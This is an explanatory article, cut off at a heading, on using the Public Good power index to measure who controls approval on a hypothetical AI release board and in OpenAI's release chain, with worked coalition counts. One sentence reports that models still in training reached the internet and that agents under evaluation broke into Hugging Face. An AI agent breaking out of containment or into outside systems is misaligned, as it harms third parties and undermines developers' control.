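# Measuring Decision Power on a Frontier AI Release Board with the Public Good Index

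## Why equal votes need not mean equal power

A power index measures how far a committee's voting rule lets each member affect the outcome. Scholars have proposed many such indices and applied them mostly to bodies such as the US Electoral College, the Council of the EU and the UN Security Council. One of them, the Public Good index, scores a member by how often that member belongs to a group just large enough to decide. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) notes that it is also called the Holler-Packel index, after Manfred Holler and Edward Packel, who gave it an axiomatic basis. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to a board that approves AI models, so using it there means extending a general theory to a new case.

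### Approving a training run and approving a release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", since next year's models will replace this year's as the most capable. Lawmakers need a firmer definition. California's SB 53, whose definitions appear on the legal site Counsel Stack, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The definition in a US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, is based on ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of their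 hacking skills. The administration has not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists which models it covers as an open question.

The choice of definition matters in practice for an approval board because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but can test abilities only once there is a model.

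Votes on training runs and votes on releases differ in timing in the same way. When a board votes on a training run, the model does not exist yet, so members have only a plan, a computing budget, a forecast of the model's abilities and an account of how the developer will contain it. When they vote on a release, they have a finished model and test results, and they decide who may use it and with what safeguards. If they refuse, the model still runs inside the company, which can be dangerous. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's governance, reports that models OpenAI was still training got onto the internet, and that agents under evaluation later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A vote against release would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI handles the two decisions separately. It paused some training and evaluation of a model called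 Astra as the model neared a critical level of hacking ability, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28, 2026, before Astra had been released.

Company executives, board members and governments can stop a release today. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, has the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

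### The five-seat board

None of those arrangements puts a company, governments and outsiders around one table with a vote each. The five-seat board does, and it is an invention, small enough that a patient reader can list every possible vote. Its members are a developer, a national regulator, an allied government, an independent evaluator and a public-interest member. Its charter has five clauses:

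- Each member has one vote, and the board approves an application when at least three members vote yes.
- The threshold is three of the five seats, however many members turn up, so an abstention or an absence works as a no.
- Training and release take separate votes under the same rule.
- Members answer yes or no to the application as the developer filed it.
- The result binds the developer, which may neither train nor release without approval. Approval does not oblige it to do either.

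The second clause can change how many votes approval takes. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out that a board can also take its majority from the members present, as Meta's Oversight Board does. If the five-seat board did this with a quorum of three, two members could approve a frontier model.

A member's power can differ from the weight of their vote, even in a very small committee. Schuett and colleagues discuss voting power only briefly. They ask how much each vote should count, and expect the question to be irrelevant for most boards because "one person, one vote" is so commonsensical. They are probably right about the weight of votes, but that leaves open how much power each member has.

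*Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?* (Sascha Kurz, 2018) gives an example with three members who hold 47, 36 and 17 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two do, since even the two smallest hold 53 per cent together. Kurz concludes that all three arguably have the same influence on the decision, despite their unequal votes.

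The percentages can change a lot without affecting this. Kurz lists other distributions that produce the same committee, among them 2, 49 and 49 per cent, so a member could drop from 47 per cent to 2 without losing any power. But a rise from 47 to 51 per cent would let that member decide everything alone, and at exactly 50 it could block every decision, because a majority takes more than half and the other two would have only 50 per cent between them. Stefan Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) shows that a near-identical council, with 48, 37 and 15 per cent, can be described just as well by giving each member one vote and requiring two, which makes it obvious that the members have equal power.

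### Who can pass a decision, and who can stop one

The list of groups that can pass a decision stays fixed while the percentages change. Game theorists call such a list a simple game, provided that a group able to pass a decision can still pass it when members are added. In symbols, a function *v* gives each group *S* the value 1 if it can pass the decision and 0 if it cannot. The value is 0 for the empty group and 1 for the full board, and *v*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*T*) whenever *T* contains everyone in *S*.

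The five members of the board can split into yes and no votes in 2^5 = 32 ways. Sixteen of these splits lead to approval: ten with three yes votes, five with four, and one with all five. The yes voters in each of these sixteen splits form a winning coalition, which is any group with enough votes to approve, whether or not its members agreed to vote together.

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any one of its members left. On the five-seat board, the minimal winning coalitions are the ten groups of three. Napel explains that these groups are enough to define the voting rule, because every larger winning group contains at least one of them.

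A member is critical in a winning coalition if its departure would turn that coalition into a losing one. If only the developer, the regulator and the evaluator vote yes, each is critical because two votes are not enough for approval. If the allied government also votes yes, none of the four is critical, because three yes votes would remain if any one of them withdrew. Whether a member is critical therefore depends on who else votes yes, and can change from one vote to the next.

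Each member of the five-seat board belongs to six of the ten minimal winning coalitions. Swapping the developer and the public-interest member throughout the list leaves it unchanged, so the charter's voting rule itself gives equal power to members with equal votes. Power can become unequal when people add clauses around the vote or leave them out, even if every member keeps one vote.

A blocking coalition is a group whose refusal is enough to stop approval. On a five-member board with a threshold of three, blocking a model takes three members, the same number as approving one. If the threshold rises to four, any two members can block. All members still have equal votes, but the developer now has to win over three colleagues instead of two, and an opponent needs only one ally. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a threshold could bias a board towards inaction, though some founders would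 want that bias on a board meant to hold back dangerous models.

If the founders keep the threshold at three but require the regulator to be one of the three, the regulator becomes a veto member, meaning that nothing passes without it. Of the ten possible groups of three, only the six that include the regulator still win. Although everybody still casts one vote, the regulator belongs to all six winning groups and each other member belongs to three. The regulator still needs two colleagues to pass a proposal, so any three of the other four members can block it.

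At the other extreme, a member is powerless if its vote never changes the result (a "null player" in the literature). On this board, a conflict-of-interest rule is the most likely way to create one. The charter lets the developer vote on its own model, which many people would find hard to accept, and Schuett and colleagues hold that members with a conflict must abstain. If the developer must always abstain and the threshold stays at three, approval takes three of the other four members. There are four such groups, and the developer is in none of them, so it has no power over the vote, although it keeps its seat and can still take part in the discussion.

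A member can also cast its vote and still have no power. Suppose the developer, the regulator and the allied government have three votes each, the evaluator and the public-interest member have one each, and a decision requires six of the eleven. Any two large members have the six votes needed, but one large member and both small ones have only five. The evaluator and the public-interest member could therefore never affect a decision, and the three large members would be in the same position as Kurz's three.

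The last role, dictator, matters most for a release board. A dictator is a member who can approve or refuse a release alone. Even with one vote per member, the board would have a dictator if the charter's final clause were removed, because the vote would then be only advice. The five members would still vote, and three would still make a majority, but the developer would then do what it had already decided to do. If the outcome in question is whether the model is released, the developer alone would be a winning coalition, no group without it would win, and the other four members would be powerless.

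This case is realistic. Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI ethics boards in 2023 and found only one that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on content moderation. They also thought it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make the decisions of a board inside a company legally binding. They add that an advisory board can still exert pressure by publishing its view, and its members can do so by resigning. These methods may work very well, but they are not votes, so a list of winning coalitions doesn't include them.

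### Power on paper and influence in practice

A priori power is power that follows from the voting rules alone, without regard to what members want or know. Napel acknowledges that it may help little in predicting a particular vote. Members' interests, skill at argument and friendships all interact with the rule and may outweigh it. A priori power is meant for comparing the roles that a rule gives to different members, finding out who gains from a change of rule, or designing a fair rule before anybody knows which questions will come up. Nobody yet knows which questions a new release board will face, since it has a charter but no record.

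Once a board has a voting record, an analyst can try to infer each member's influence from it, but winning often is weak evidence of power. Napel considers an idealised case in which every member votes yes or no independently and with even odds. A member's chance of being on the winning side is then one half, plus half the chance that its vote is critical. A powerless member therefore wins 50 per cent of the time. On the five-seat board, where a member's vote is critical when the other four split two against two, each member wins 11 times in 16, or about 69 per cent of the time. It would be hard to tell a member of this board from a powerless one by counting wins over a dozen decisions. A member that always votes with the majority may also be following it rather than leading it.

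A committee can also influence a release without a vote. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release. He later testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model many other times, according to Not For Private Gain. An analyst could not have learned of any of these delays from the committee's powers alone, and would have missed most of them by counting only formal requests.

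An analyst of the five-seat board still has to begin with the rules, and can use the list of minimal winning coalitions to look for a member with too much power. *The power of the largest player* (2018) notes that a veto member belongs to every minimal winning coalition and a powerless member belongs to none. A dictator is even easier to spot, because the only minimal winning coalition is the dictator alone. Most boards worth worrying about will fall between these extremes, with a developer or government that seems to get its way even though other members also appear on the list. It is less clear whether counting minimal winning coalitions can show that one member decides in those cases too.

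## Writing the board's rules as a voting game

Counting minimal winning coalitions can reveal a dominant member only if the list of coalitions is correct. Somebody has to write that list from charters, contracts and statutes, and this step requires most of the judgement. The arithmetic afterwards is mechanical, and on a board with equal votes and no other rules, anyone can predict the result.

Abe (2026) points out in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a board's members are interchangeable exactly when its rule is a plain quota, under which any *k* of the *n* members can approve. Each member then belongs to the same number of minimal winning coalitions. The Public Good index divides each member's number by the total across members, so everybody scores 1/*n*. On the five-seat board, with a threshold of three, each member belongs to six such coalitions, the total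 is 30, and the score is 20 per cent. With a threshold of four, each member would belong to four, the total would be 20, and the score would still be 20 per cent. The founders could set any threshold from one to five without changing the score.

An analyst who calculates the index only from the charter's rule of "one vote each, three to approve" therefore learns nothing new. The analyst also has to look at the charter's other clauses and at people and powers that the charter leaves out.

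### From documents to a list of coalitions

The first step is to list everyone whose consent or refusal can change the outcome, including people with no seat on the board. Listing too many people is safer than listing too few. Abe notes that adding powerless members does not change the minimal winning coalitions. An actor who turns out to have no power therefore scores zero and does not affect the other scores, but omitting someone with a veto can change every score.

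The analyst then specifies the exact question. The five-seat board votes separately on training and release, and "release" can mean offering a model to the public, to a few vetted customers or only to the company's own staff. Each of these may need different people's consent. The analyst also specifies whether the question is about the vote or what happens afterward, because "Does the board approve this application?" and "Does the public get this model?" can have different answers.

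The next rule is the default, which is the outcome if the board makes no decision. If two members of the five-seat board miss a meeting and the other three vote two to one against a model, the application fails under the charter because it has one yes vote and needs three. If the founders had instead written that a model is released unless three members object within 30 days, the same votes and absences would have released it.

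The remaining clauses, on quorum, abstention, casting vote, veto, override and recusal, are added one at a time. A veto removes groups from the list. The best-known example is the UN Security Council, where, in Abe's description, a proposal needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. This gives 210 minimal winning coalitions, all of which include the five permanent members, even though each country has only one vote.

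An override restores some of the winning coalitions that a veto removes. If the regulator on the five-seat board had a veto but the other four members could unanimously overrule it, those four would form a seventh minimal winning coalition alongside the six that include the regulator, and the regulator would no longer be a veto member.

A casting vote only matters if there can be a tie. It would have no effect on the five-seat board, where an abstention counts as a no and approval always takes three yes votes, but it can matter a lot on a board of four. The analyst also has to check whether the threshold falls when a member is recused. If it drops from three to two when the developer withdraws, any two of the remaining four members can approve a model even if the other two object.

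Quorums and abstentions cause more trouble, because they don't always fit into a list of winning coalitions at all.

### The developer's unwritten veto

The five-seat charter gives nobody a veto. Once an application is before the board, any three members can approve it, with or without the developer. Under the charter's last clause, though, approval does not oblige the developer to train or release anything, and in practice nobody outside the company can make it do so. The public gets the model only if the developer also wants to release it, so the developer is a veto member if the game covers the whole release decision.

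The table gives both readings and shows what happens to each if a conflict-of-interest rule bars the developer from the board's vote while the threshold stays at three.

| Question | Minimal winning coalitions | Developer's score | Score of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the board approve the application? | Any three of the five (10) | 20% | 20% |
| Is the model released? | The developer and any two others (6) | 33.3% | 16.7% |
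| Does the board approve, with the developer recused? | Any three of the other four (4) | 0% | 25% |
| Is the model released, with the developer recused? | The developer and any three others (4) | 25% | 18.75% |

The recused developer has no power over the application but still has the highest score over the release, because it can withhold the model even when a conflict-of-interest rule takes away its vote.

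Developers do use this power. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. The post presents the delays as the company's own decision and mentions no outside order.

Both readings are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. The application reading is better for comparing board members, since a developer that has filed has already decided not to use its veto. The release reading is better for asking who determines whether a model reaches the public, but it can mislead someone who worries mainly about a developer pushing a dangerous model past the board. The developer scores twice as much as any other member in that reading, but its extra power is only the power to withhold a model. It still needs two other members to release one, as it does in the application reading. The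 veto may give the developer more power in negotiations than its score reflects, because a developer that can walk away can also refuse conditions, but the list of coalitions doesn't account for negotiations.

The scores also depend on whether the analyst asks who can release the model or who can block its release. The developer can block a release alone, and so can any three of the other four members together, which makes five minimal blocking coalitions. The developer belongs to one of these and each other member belongs to three, so the same formula gives the developer 1/13, or about 8 per cent, and the others 3/13, or about 23 per cent each. The only member that can block a release alone now has the lowest score, even though the board's rules are the same. This happens because the index counts the minimal coalitions a member belongs to, and a member that can block alone belongs to only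 one. It is sensible always to score the game in which "yes" means approval or release, and to list the blocking coalitions beside it without scoring them.

### OpenAI's approval chain

OpenAI decides on releases through a chain of people rather than a single group, but the same steps turn the chain into a voting game. Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes most of this chain. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Above the chief executive, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board of directors can reverse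 them.

Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, before the company's restructuring, but it still seems to describe the chain correctly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for Californian and EU law, refers back to Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) also wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the advisory group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

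The committee's powers appear in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the California Attorney General and OpenAI signed when the company restructured. Under one paragraph, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within the company's risk thresholds. Another gives it an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. These imply different defaults. If the committee never makes a decision about a model, the company can release it under a power to halt but not under a right of approval. Kolter referred in his court testimony to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee looks at them before release but does not settle what happens if the review is never finished.

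The committee's size is also uncertain. Fortune counted four members in November 2025, Kolter and three others. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which makes five if nobody has left. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, and in that job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. Because the recusal applies to his agency work, it doesn't seem to reduce the number of votes on the committee.

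The memorandum contains no voting rule for the committee. One might appear in the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, or in the contract that secures its approval right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose both documents. Until OpenAI does, any encoding of the chain rests on an assumption about the committee's voting rule.

A reasonable rule to start with is that a committee of four can halt a release by three votes. A release then needs the chief executive and at least two committee members who do not object. There are six minimal winning coalitions. The chief executive is in all of them, and each committee member is in three. This is the same game as the five-seat board's release decision, with the chief executive in the developer's place. The next table shows how much the scores change under other plausible rules.

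| Assumed committee rule | Minimal winning coalitions for release | Chief executive | Each committee member | Advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, three objections halt | Chief executive and any two (6) | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Four members, three must approve | Chief executive and any three (4) | 25% | 18.75% | 0% |
| Four members, chair breaks ties | Chief executive, chair and any one other; or chief executive and the three others (4) | 30.8% | Chair 23.1%, others 15.4% | 0% |
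| Five members, three objections halt or three must approve | Chief executive and any three (10) | 25% | 15% | 0% |

With four members, a power to halt and a right to approve give different lists, because a two-two split releases the model under the first and stops it under the second. With five members, they give the same list if everyone answers, and the rules differ only in how they treat silence.

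The chief executive's score varies between 25 and 33 per cent, so quoting it to a decimal place would overstate its precision. Under all four rules, no release happens without the chief executive, and the Safety Advisory Group scores zero. That zero applies only to the release decision. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group has the final say, and its chair has the last word within the group. The group can also influence the release decision through the evidence it reviews, which is different from voting on it.

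The board's power to reverse decisions is harder to encode because the framework does not limit it to reversing approvals. On a literal reading, the board could order a release that the chief executive had refused, so the chief executive would have no veto. Since the board could also reverse an approval, it would be a dictator if treated as one body, and the game would reduce to the directors' own voting rule.

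This reading is hard to believe after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible soon left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode does not directly test what would happen in a dispute over a release. But it does suggest that the board's power over a chief executive is weaker than the written rules imply. Employees and investors can't simply be added as players, because nobody knows how many of them it takes to win. It is better to encode the chain once with the board's override and once without it, and to report both results.

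Anthropic's chain of authority over releases is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about the company's prospectus that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer release decisions to the board. A trust appoints most of the board's members. An analyst would have to start from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which two executives normally decide.

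### Governments outside the charter

The US government has no seat in OpenAI's chain, but it intervened in several releases in 2026. Its powers differ, so each needs its own entry.

One is review before release. The June executive order, as Conner describes it, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. A government that may examine a model but cannot block its release belongs to no minimal winning coalition, just like the Safety Advisory Group, even if its opinion is influential.

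In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models, which came back on July 1. The government had no formal veto over the original release, because its consent was not a condition, but it plainly had one over whether the models were still available a month later.

The government also seems to control who gets some restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need official approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for sharing models with advanced hacking skills. The companies previously drew up these lists themselves. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. The government has a veto over each name if the sources are right, but is powerless over the lists if the White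 House is right and a developer can ignore a refusal. The documents don't establish which account is correct, but the veto is probably the more realistic encoding, because after the June withdrawals a developer has good reason to think that ignoring a refusal would harm it.

A government veto over release changes the members' scores on the five-seat board considerably. If the government has no seat, a release needs the developer, the government and any two of the other four members. The developer and the government score 25 per cent each, and the other four score 12.5 per cent each. If the government instead directs the national regulator, one actor holds both the veto and a vote, and a release needs the developer, the regulator and any one of the remaining three members. There are only three such groups, and the developer and the regulator are in all of them, so each scores 33.3 per cent.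 The allied government, the evaluator and the public-interest member score 11.1 per cent each.

The list of actors can also depend on the region. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not explain in that document whether they could stop a release in the EU. They belong on the list for a question about Europe, with a note that their power is unknown, but can be left out for a question about the United States.

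### Abstentions and graded answers

In a simple game, each member has two possible votes and the board has two possible results. The five-seat charter fits because an abstention or an absence counts as a no. If the founders replaced that clause with a majority of the members present and a quorum of three, there would no longer be a fixed list of winning coalitions. If the developer and the regulator voted yes and one other member attended and voted no, the application would pass two to one. If all three others attended and voted no, it would fail two to three. Whether the developer and the regulator formed a winning coalition would therefore depend on how many other members attended and voted no.

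The quorum rule prevents the board from deciding when only the developer and the regulator attend. If both support a model, a third member who opposes it can block it by staying away, but attending to vote against it would complete the quorum and get the model approved.

The Security Council has a milder version of the problem. By long-standing practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, so a list that counts abstentions as no votes overstates how often the veto applies.

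Kurz (2021), in *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval*, extends the index to boards with more than two answers or more than two results. Each member picks a level from 0 upwards, and the rule turns the members' levels into a result, also numbered from 0. Raising a member's level must never lower the result. In place of minimal winning coalitions, Kurz uses minimal critical vectors. These are sets of answers that produce a result above 0 and would produce a lower one if any member lowered its answer. A member's value is the sum of the results of all the minimal critical vectors in which its answer is above 0:

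Ψ*ᵢ*(*v*) = Σ *v*(*x*), over all minimal critical vectors *x* with *xᵢ* ≠ 0.

Dividing each member's value by the sum of all members' values gives that member's share. If there are only two answers and two results, this share is the ordinary Public Good index.

A release board could easily need the extension. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available while limiting its most advanced hacking abilities at first to a small group of testers, a decision between a plain yes and a plain no. Suppose the five members can answer 0 for refusal, 1 for release to vetted users and 2 for general release. Vetted users get the model if at least three members answer 1 or higher. The public gets it if at least three members, including the regulator, answer 2.

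There are ten minimal critical vectors with result 1, in each of which three members answer 1 and the rest answer 0. There are six with result 2, in which the regulator and two others answer 2. The regulator is in six of the vectors with result 1 and all six with result 2, so its value is 6 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 18. Each other member has 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12. The total is 66, which gives the regulator 27 per cent and each other member 18 per cent.

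These shares depend on the numbering. General release counts twice as much as release to vetted users only because its label is 2, and nobody has shown that it matters twice as much. Kurz also offers a variant that counts only how far the result drops when a member lowers its answer by one step. With that variant, the regulator's share falls to 25 per cent and each other member's rises to 18.75 per cent.

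The extension can handle a member who attends and abstains, as long as abstaining is never worse for a proposal than voting no. It can't handle the quorum rule above, because under that rule a member's switch from voting no to staying away can turn an approval into a failure. The founders would do better to change that clause than to look for an index that works with it.

For most release boards, it would be simpler to split a graded decision into yes-or-no questions and score the members on each one. On this board, each of the five members scores 20 per cent on whether vetted users may have the model. The regulator scores 33.3 per cent on general release, and the other four members score 16.7 per cent each. A reader can check both sets of scores by hand, and nobody has to decide how many restricted releases are worth one general release.

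## Calculating the index step by step

Once the analyst has a list of minimal winning coalitions, calculating the Public Good index takes only counting and division. If *m*(*i*) is the number of minimal winning coalitions that contain member *i*, the member's score is

*h*(*i*) = *m*(*i*) / Σ *m*(*j*), with the sum running over all members *j*.

Kurz calls the count *m*(*i*) the raw index. The denominator is the number of memberships, not the number of coalitions, so a coalition of three adds three to it. *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) defines the denominator directly as the sum of the sizes of all minimal winning coalitions.

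A member's score is therefore its share of all memberships in minimal winning coalitions, not the fraction of those coalitions it belongs to. A veto member belongs to all of them, but its score is 1 divided by their average size, so it scores 1 only if it is a dictator. The UN Security Council has 210 minimal winning coalitions of nine members each, which gives 1,890 memberships. A permanent member belongs to all 210 coalitions and scores 210/1,890, or about 11 per cent. An elected member belongs to 84 of them, or 40 per cent, and scores 84/1,890, or about 4.4 per cent.

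Holler (2019), in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*, explains that the denominator only makes the scores sum to 1. Each member of a coalition gets full credit for it, whatever the coalition's size, and the denominator doesn't imply that members divide anything between them.

### Two boards by hand

Let D, R, A, E and P stand for the developer, the regulator, the allied government, the evaluator and the public-interest member. Under a simple majority, the minimal winning coalitions are DRA, DRE, DRP, DAE, DAP, DEP, RAE, RAP, REP and AEP. Each member belongs to six of them. Ten coalitions of three make 30 memberships in total, so each member's index is 6/30, or 1/5.

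If the regulator has a veto and still needs two of the other four, the four coalitions without R can no longer win, leaving DRA, DRE, DRP, RAE, RAP and REP.

| Member | Count, plain majority | Score | Count, regulator's veto | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 6 | 1/5 | 6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 6 | 1/5 | 3 | 1/6 |
| All memberships | 30 | 1 | 18 | 1 |

The regulator's count is six on both boards, and its score rises only because the veto halves every other member's count. An analyst comparing two charters should probably report the counts along with the scores, since a member's score can change even when its count does not.

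*Pathology or Revelation?* (Holler, 2011) gives an example with the same structure. Five people decide whether to pollute a lake, which stays clean only if person 1 and at least two of the others choose not to pollute it. Person 1 belongs to six minimal winning coalitions and the others to three each. Person 1 has the lowest score when the index instead measures the power to bring about the pollution, just as a developer with a veto does when it measures the power to block a release.

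When a board adds a veto, its minimal winning coalitions do not have to be listed again from scratch. Safokem (2023) proves that if some or all of the old minimal winning coalitions now need a newcomer's consent, and nothing else changes, the old members keep their counts and their scores all shrink by the same proportion. For example, if a government outside the board gains a veto over release, it joins all six of the coalitions that include the developer and two others. Total memberships rise from 18 to 24, so every other member's score falls by a quarter.

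### Where the formula came from

The idea is much older than the formula. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. The next year he published a pamphlet with a rough attempt to measure that power. Felsenthal and Machover think Martin related a voter's power only to the number of minimal winning coalitions it belongs to, which would make Holler's index the closest modern equivalent.

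Holler first used the count in 1978 to study the Finnish parliament and the governments its parties had formed since 1948. Some larger parties scored lower than smaller ones, and he wrote at the time that this cast doubt on the index's validity. In 1982 he gave the index its public-good interpretation, in which everyone in the winning coalition enjoys a policy in full, so there is nothing to split. *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) also recounts his reason for ignoring larger coalitions: if joining a coalition is a burden, people will purposely form only those in which every member matters.

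### The four axioms

In 1983, Holler and Packel published a set of conditions, or axioms, that only this index satisfies. Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera (2024), in *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices*, state them formally. In plain words they are:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to 1.
- Null player: a powerless member scores 0.
- Symmetry: two members score the same if either could replace the other in any coalition without changing the result.
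- Mergeability: when two games are combined, each member's new score is the average of its two old scores, weighted by the number of memberships in each game. This applies only if no minimal winning coalition of one game contains, or is identical to, one of the other.

The five-seat board illustrates mergeability. Under a plain majority, it has ten minimal winning coalitions. Six include the regulator and have 18 memberships in total, and the other four have 12. The regulator scores 1/3 in the game made of the six and 0 in the game made of the four. Weighting these scores by memberships gives it a combined score of (18 × 1/3 + 12 × 0) / 30 = 1/5. Each other member scores 1/6 in the first game and 1/4 in the second, for a combined score of (18 × 1/6 + 12 × 1/4) / 30 = 1/5.

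Splitting a game further, into games with one minimal winning coalition each, shows why no other index satisfies all four axioms. In a one-coalition game, everybody outside the coalition is powerless and scores 0. The *s* members inside are interchangeable and their scores sum to 1, so each scores 1/*s*. Every simple game is a merger of these one-coalition games, each weighted by its number of memberships, *s*. A member therefore gets *s* × 1/*s* = 1 for every minimal winning coalition it belongs to. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of memberships gives the formula.

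If this proof gave every coalition the same weight regardless of size, it would lead to the Deegan–Packel index, which splits the credit for a coalition among its members. Armijos-Toro and colleagues point out that the characterisations of the two indices differ only in the mergeability axiom. Few people will have a firm opinion about how scores should average across merged games, so this axiom seems to describe the Public Good Index more than it justifies it. Any reason to prefer its weighting has to come from the idea of a public good.

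Napel (1999) proved in *The Holler-Packel Axiomatization of the Public Good Index Completed* that the axioms are independent, meaning that none follows from the other three. For example, giving every member 1/*n* in every game satisfies all of them except the null-player axiom. In *Axiomatizing the Public Good Index via merging and new arrival properties*, Safokem, Mekuko and Moyouwou (2021) gave an axiomatization that keeps efficiency and replaces the other three axioms with two new ones, including the newcomer rule that explains the effect of the government's veto.

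### Larger boards

Enumeration is the simplest method for a board of up to about 20 members. A program goes through every group of members, keeps the winning ones and discards any that would still win without one of its members. Five members form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 form about a million. Thirty form more than a billion, which makes enumeration slow.

Anwander and Staudacher, in *Compute Public Good index*, document a ready-made function in CoopGame, a package for the statistics language R. The input is a list of ones and zeros showing which groups win, with 31 entries for a five-member board because it leaves out the empty group. The package can also build this list from votes and a threshold. To enter the regulator's veto in that form, the analyst can give the regulator three votes and everyone else one, with a threshold of five. The regulator and two others then have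 exactly five votes, while the four others together have only four. The command is

`publicGoodIndex(weightedVotingGameVector(n=5, w=c(3,1,1,1,1), q=5))`

and the result should be 1/3 followed by four scores of 1/6.

Not every charter can be rewritten as votes and a threshold. Kurz gives a four-player game that has no such weights, and a release board could easily end up with the same rule. Suppose the developer is recused and approval takes at least one of the two governments and at least one of the two outsiders, the evaluator and the public-interest member. The regulator and the evaluator can approve a model, and so can the allied government and the public-interest member, so the four members' weights must add up to at least twice the threshold. But the two governments cannot approve a model on their own, and neither can the two outsiders, so the same four weights must also add up to less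 than twice the threshold, which is impossible. The analyst has to list the coalitions instead, and finds four pairs and a score of 1/4 for each of the four members.

If a large board does have weighted votes, dynamic programming is much faster than enumeration. It solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and builds the full answer from them. *Computing power indices for weighted voting games via dynamic programming* (Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues, 2021) uses it to count the coalitions without listing them. The method sorts the members in descending order of votes, because a winning coalition is minimal if it loses when its smallest member leaves. It would then also lose if any larger member left.

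To find *m*(*i*), the program splits each coalition at member *i*. One stored table gives the number of ways the members before *i* can contribute a total of *x* votes. Another gives the number of ways *i* and some of the members after it can supply the rest of the threshold *q* but would fall short without the smallest of them. The program multiplies the two numbers for each value of *x* and adds the products to get *m*(*i*).

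Staudacher and colleagues use the example of a board with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes and a threshold of 6. If the largest member stays out, the second member needs all three small members to reach 6, which gives one minimal winning coalition. If the largest member joins with its 4 votes, the coalition needs only two more, which the second member can supply alone. This gives a second minimal winning coalition, so *m*(2) = 2.

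The running time is proportional to the threshold times the number of members. On an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory, the team's EPIC software took 0.38 seconds for 150 members and about 72 seconds for 2,000 members with a threshold of 100,000. EPIC rejects any threshold of half the votes or less, so it would not accept a five-member board on which two members can approve a release.

### Why weighted votes make the problem hard

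Aziz (2008) shows in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* that calculating the index from weights and a threshold is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Even deciding whether a member is powerless is hard. A member with one vote can be critical only if some group of the others has exactly one vote less than the threshold, and checking whether some numbers in a set add up to a given total is a classic hard problem. A method that always calculated the index quickly would also solve that problem quickly, since one could just check whether the member's score is 0.

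The dynamic programming method is consistent with this, because its running time depends on the size of the threshold, not its number of digits. If the threshold is a thousand times larger, it has only three more digits, but the method takes about a thousand times as long. This hardly matters on a release board where each member has only one or a few votes.

Once the minimal winning coalitions are listed, the calculation takes time proportional to the length of the list, because the program reads through it once and adds one to a member's count each time that member appears. Aziz proves that the Banzhaf counts are not easy to compute from the same list, because they also depend on the larger winning coalitions, many of which contain several minimal ones. The list can still be long. Under plain majority rule, a board of 20 members has 167,960 minimal winning coalitions, and a board of 30 has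 about 145 million.

### Catching mistakes

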